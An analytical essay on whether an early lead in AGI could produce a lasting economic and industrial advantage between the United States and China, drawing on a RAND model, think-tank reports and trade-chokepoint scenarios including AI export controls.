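*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, examines when an early lead in AGI would keep growing. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that rivals can't catch up. The term doesn't imply that the leader would use its wealth to coerce anyone.

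The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (T), deployment (D), hardware (H) and other capital (K). Technology is how good a bloc's AI is, deployment is how widely its economy uses AI, and hardware is the infrastructure that runs it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap is

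Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

If hardware is short, H replaces D, because AI that has nothing to run on produces nothing. After the head start ends, the gaps change as follows:

dT/dt = aT + b·min(D, H)

dD/dt = cT − eD − f·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = mY − nH

The parameter a is negative if the follower copies technology faster than the leader's AI can improve itself, and positive otherwise. The leader's AI gets better with use (b), better AI spreads further through the economy (c), and higher income pays for more hardware (m). The follower catches up in deployment at rate e and in hardware at rate n, and f measures how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment.

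Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on how quickly investors respond to higher productivity and whether there is enough hardware.

| | Plenty of hardware | Hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The leader's AI improves through use, which leads to more use | Higher income buys hardware, which allows more use |
| Slow investment | The same process, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware and other capital build each other up gradually |

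With fast investment and plenty of hardware, a lead shrinks if a is negative and its absolute value times e is greater than b times c. If a is −0.2 and e is 0.2, the first product is 0.04. When b and c are both 0.1, the second product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. When they are both 0.9, the second product is 0.81 and the gap grows at a rate of 0.7 per year, doubling about every year. Because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two countries, each doubling squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold.

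A hardware shortage makes the gap grow much more slowly. With m at 0.1 and n at 0.2, the gap in the last example would grow at 0.15 a year and take four and a half years to double. The leader can still pull away, because its higher income buys more hardware, but the follower has much longer to respond.

### How often the leader pulls away

Nobody knows the right values for these letters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and half the runs had fast investment. The table averages the results for fast and slow investment.

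| Head start | Follower catches up | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

About 21 percent of the runs converged, 28 percent diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and 51 percent reached one. A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs diverged, but it made 100-fold gaps more common. Fast investment also made them more common, with 54 percent of runs reaching one, compared with 47 percent under slow investment.

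These percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that the leader's AI improves itself faster than followers can copy it. All of those runs diverged, and they made up 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, more than half converged and only about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap. The results therefore depend mainly on whether the intelligence explosion sustains itself, which is an open question.

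Divergence can also be small. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

Withholding inputs may help a follower much more against a lead in factories and hardware than against one in AI research. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower introduced a package of controls on chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader had five times its income. If the leader's AI was improving itself, even the strongest version of the package prevented a 100-fold gap only 12 percent of the time. If it wasn't, the medium version worked 68 percent of the time and the strongest 93 percent, though these figures come from only about 80 runs.

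Sytsma concludes that the timing of such measures matters more than their strength. This is convincing for the runs with self-improving AI but less so for the others, where tripling the strength of late controls raised their success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

The model's biggest omission for industrial competition is trade in different goods. In the model, each bloc makes a single good and has a single kind of hardware, so a bloc with enough income can always build more. In reality, an American robot maker could have plenty of money and still be unable to get magnets. The model can represent an embargo only as a general slowdown, and it can't show what happens when the follower makes something the leader needs.

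In each run of the model, the leader starts ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware. The United States and China don't fit this pattern, because the United States leads in AI and chips while China leads in most kinds of factories. The model also assumes that AGI can replace any worker and that people keep control of it.

### Losing the race to AGI but winning the industrial one

A simple calculation shows how a country could reach AGI second and still end up with more industry. Suppose the United States and China start with their present shares of world manufacturing, and the United States reaches AGI first. Its output then grows at a rate of 0.49 a year. China's output stays constant until it also reaches AGI, then grows at 0.59 a year because China builds faster.

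| American lead in reaching AGI | US output relative to China's when China gets AGI | Time until China overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | Already level |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 5 years |
| 3 years | 2.6 | 10 years |

This may overstate the United States' prospects, since it would first have to shift its industry towards machinery and metals. On the other hand, it ignores China's shortage of advanced chips, and American AI could use its extra years to design better machines or shorten construction times. The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If both countries grew at 0.59, China would never overcome a two-year American lead.

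Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage. One listener agreed that large-scale coordination could outweigh an early lead in AGI. A government that doesn't have to win elections can waive permits, clear land and direct banks to lend to robot factories. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that some US states have resisted new data centres over worries about jobs, living costs and the environment, while Chinese policy doesn't change with elections.

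Holding down consumption could matter even more. In Binder's model, consumption cuts growth under emergency running from 0.59 to 0.32 a year. After five years, a government that prevented all of it would have an economy nearly four times as large as that of a rival that started at the same size and did not restrict consumption. No government could go quite that far, but China already invests nearly twice as large a share of its GDP as the United States does.

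AI might also reduce the advantages of markets. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether superintelligent AI would make prices less important for running an economy. A listener replied that AI could probably work out the resources needed to make a chair, but would find it much harder to discover what people want and how much they would pay. This objection matters less for an industrial explosion than for a consumer economy, because the robots would mostly make machines for other factories.

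Another traditional weakness of authoritarian states is that they need cooperation from people they mistreat. Binder argues that full automation would make every government less dependent on its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, much as oil revenue does for some rulers today. An authoritarian state could then repress its engineers and factory workers without losing much output, and democracies would be tempted to do the same.

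The historical evidence doesn't show that authoritarian states grow more slowly. In Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind explains that scholars once expected even the best-run authoritarian states to get stuck at middle income. China has since become a leader in several advanced industries, and Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reports that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* describes research that found no clear evidence that autocracies in general grow more slowly, though it warns about countries where one leader holds power.

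A finding that autocracy carries no growth penalty does not show that it gives an advantage. Many fast-growing autocracies were poor countries that adopted technology from richer ones. An industrial explosion might resemble that kind of growth, since Binder's version needs no new technology after AGI. But a leader whom nobody dares to contradict could put a country's resources into the wrong factories, and the losses would compound.

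Democracies can also mobilize when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. China's large industrial base would give it much the same advantage under a democratic government, so its industry is a stronger reason than its regime type to think it could pull ahead. An authoritarian government might still start mobilizing sooner, before the public in a democracy accepted that there was an emergency.

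More industry wouldn't automatically bring military dominance. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's today, but Russian nuclear weapons still deter the United States. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for dominance. That might be true during very rapid technological change.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a country that built AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. It lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects. Industrial growth is only part of the first, and a country could lead in it while suffering badly from one of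 the others.

CNAS divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. An industrial lead could build up quickly in the third phase, but the country without AGI might try to catch up or interfere. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing it. It also calls for diplomatic channels, and in May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set one up for AI. CNAS describes its analysis as informed speculation, but its recommendations show why a leading country can't count on several years without interference.

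### Trade, separation and an early cut-off

The next table compares possible outcomes for two equal blocs that would otherwise both grow at 0.59 a year. The separation case uses Davidson's illustration of a sudden end to trade, in which output falls to a third. The cut-off cases use the earlier example of a country that stalls for two and a half years after losing an essential input. The delay is how much later the world reaches a given output than it would with trade.

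| | World output after five years (start = 1) | Larger bloc relative to smaller | Delay to world takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade continues | 19 | 1 | None |
| The blocs suddenly separate | 6.4 | 1 | 1.9 years |
| One bloc withholds an input | 12 | 4.4 | 10 months |
| Both withhold inputs | 4.4 | 1 | 2.5 years |

If trade continues, every country has to wait for the slowest suppliers to expand. The supply of Zeiss's mirrors would limit production of advanced chips everywhere, and buyers around the world would compete for gas turbines and gearboxes. These shortages would slow AI takeoff worldwide without favouring one bloc, except where a supplier's government gave domestic buyers priority.

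Trade would probably also spread industry across many countries. Davidson expects American AI companies to sell their services to factories abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are there. In his example, American AI directs workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German owners might keep most of the profit. The United States could then lead in AI while most of the new industry is in other countries.

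If the United States and its allies stopped trading with China, each side would have to produce what it now imports from the other. The United States and its allies would need more refineries, magnet plants and battery factories, while China would need to make advanced chips and the most accurate machine tools. AI takeoff would slow worldwide because both sides would spend years duplicating plants that already exist elsewhere. Either side could end up ahead, depending on which replaced its missing inputs first.

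Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and it would do much less economic damage. A bloc that built its own magnet plants before it stopped buying Chinese magnets would grow more slowly for a while, but its output would never have to fall. The threefold drop in output from a sudden separation is only an illustration, and Germany's experience without Russian gas suggests that output in most industries would fall by less. Chipmaking output could fall by much more, because no substitute could quickly replace ASML.

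If one bloc withholds an essential input and the other can't retaliate, this mainly changes who leads. The world loses only ten months in the table because the withholding bloc keeps growing. American chip controls roughly fit this pattern, holding China back while American data centres keep expanding.

A country that controls an input can sometimes do more damage by waiting to withhold it. A Chinese magnet embargo at the start of a robot build-up would cause only a short delay, and it would warn other countries to build their own magnet plants. An embargo would do more damage if China waited until those countries needed tens of millions of robots a year and they hadn't prepared.

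Some chokepoints could slow AI development worldwide because neither bloc can replace them quickly. CFR reports that the United States is expected to have only about 28 percent of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032, even after TSMC's investment in Arizona, so a war that stopped production in Taiwan would hurt both blocs. An unrelated conflict can also cut off supplies. In early 2026, war with Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, including Qatari helium used in chipmaking.

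### Does mutual dependence restrain both sides?

Nvidia needs minerals from China to make chips that Chinese companies want to buy. CFR argues that this kind of dependence means no country can win economically on its own. That is true for the next few years, but the US and Chinese governments are both trying to reduce their dependence on each other.

The table shows why each side has some reason for restraint. A bloc that withholds an input could end up 4.4 times as large as its rival, but if the rival immediately does the same, both lose two and a half years and neither gains. Governments that expect a quick and equally damaging response should therefore keep trading.

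This balance weakens when one side can replace its missing inputs faster. If one bloc needed a year less than the other to do so, a mutual cut-off would leave it 1.8 times as large as the other. It might then prefer a cut-off to continued trade, especially if it cared more about its lead than its income. Each side therefore wants to develop substitutes quickly, and has a reason to use its own chokepoint before the other side has developed them.

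Both effects have already appeared. China paused its widest rare earth controls after talks with the United States in 2025, and both governments have avoided cutting off everything at once. But American chip controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers, and Chinese mineral controls helped persuade other governments to pay for magnet plants. Japan's slow progress after 2010 suggests that the pressure to replace foreign supplies fades once they are cheap and seem reliable again. Dependence probably restrains both sides until they can replace the inputs, and each new threat speeds up the replacement.

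Davidson suggests that a bloc with more than half of world output could credibly threaten to stop trading, and so negotiate terms that preserved its lead without giving up the benefits of trade. But a bloc made up of several countries would have to stay together. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Allies who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop any region from breaking away.

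### AI as a chokepoint

Governments can also withhold AI itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Binder notes that the government restricted one of them, Claude Fable 5, days after its release, and links the restriction to such models' hacking abilities. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

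The order was about security rather than industrial rivalry, but it showed how quickly a government could act. A factory can stockpile a year's supply of magnets, but not access to an AI that runs in another country's data centre. If foreign AI managed its production and controlled its robots, the factory might have to stop on the day it lost access.

How long a country could use access to its AI as a chokepoint would depend on the alternatives. Soon after the first AGI appeared, a rival's model that was six months behind might be unable to run a factory. A few years later, several countries would probably have models that could, including some that anyone could download. A model can't be withdrawn from people who have already downloaded it, although they would still need chips to run it. AI is therefore likely to be a powerful chokepoint for a short time, while restrictions on chips could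 matter for much longer.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls, which would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

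As drafted, these rules wouldn't stop a foreign company from using a Chinese model over the internet. They could matter more if China developed the best AI for running robots and factories, because such systems often need to run on computers inside the plant. A Chinese robot maker might then need a licence to install its best software abroad, even if it was free to sell the robots.

The United States would lose a lot by withholding AI from most of the world. Davidson points out that American AI companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese rivals. The country would also give up the chance to use foreign factories while it still had too few of its own. It could avoid much of these losses by restricting only China and continuing to supply its allies, but then it would have to stop customers in dozens of countries from giving China access.
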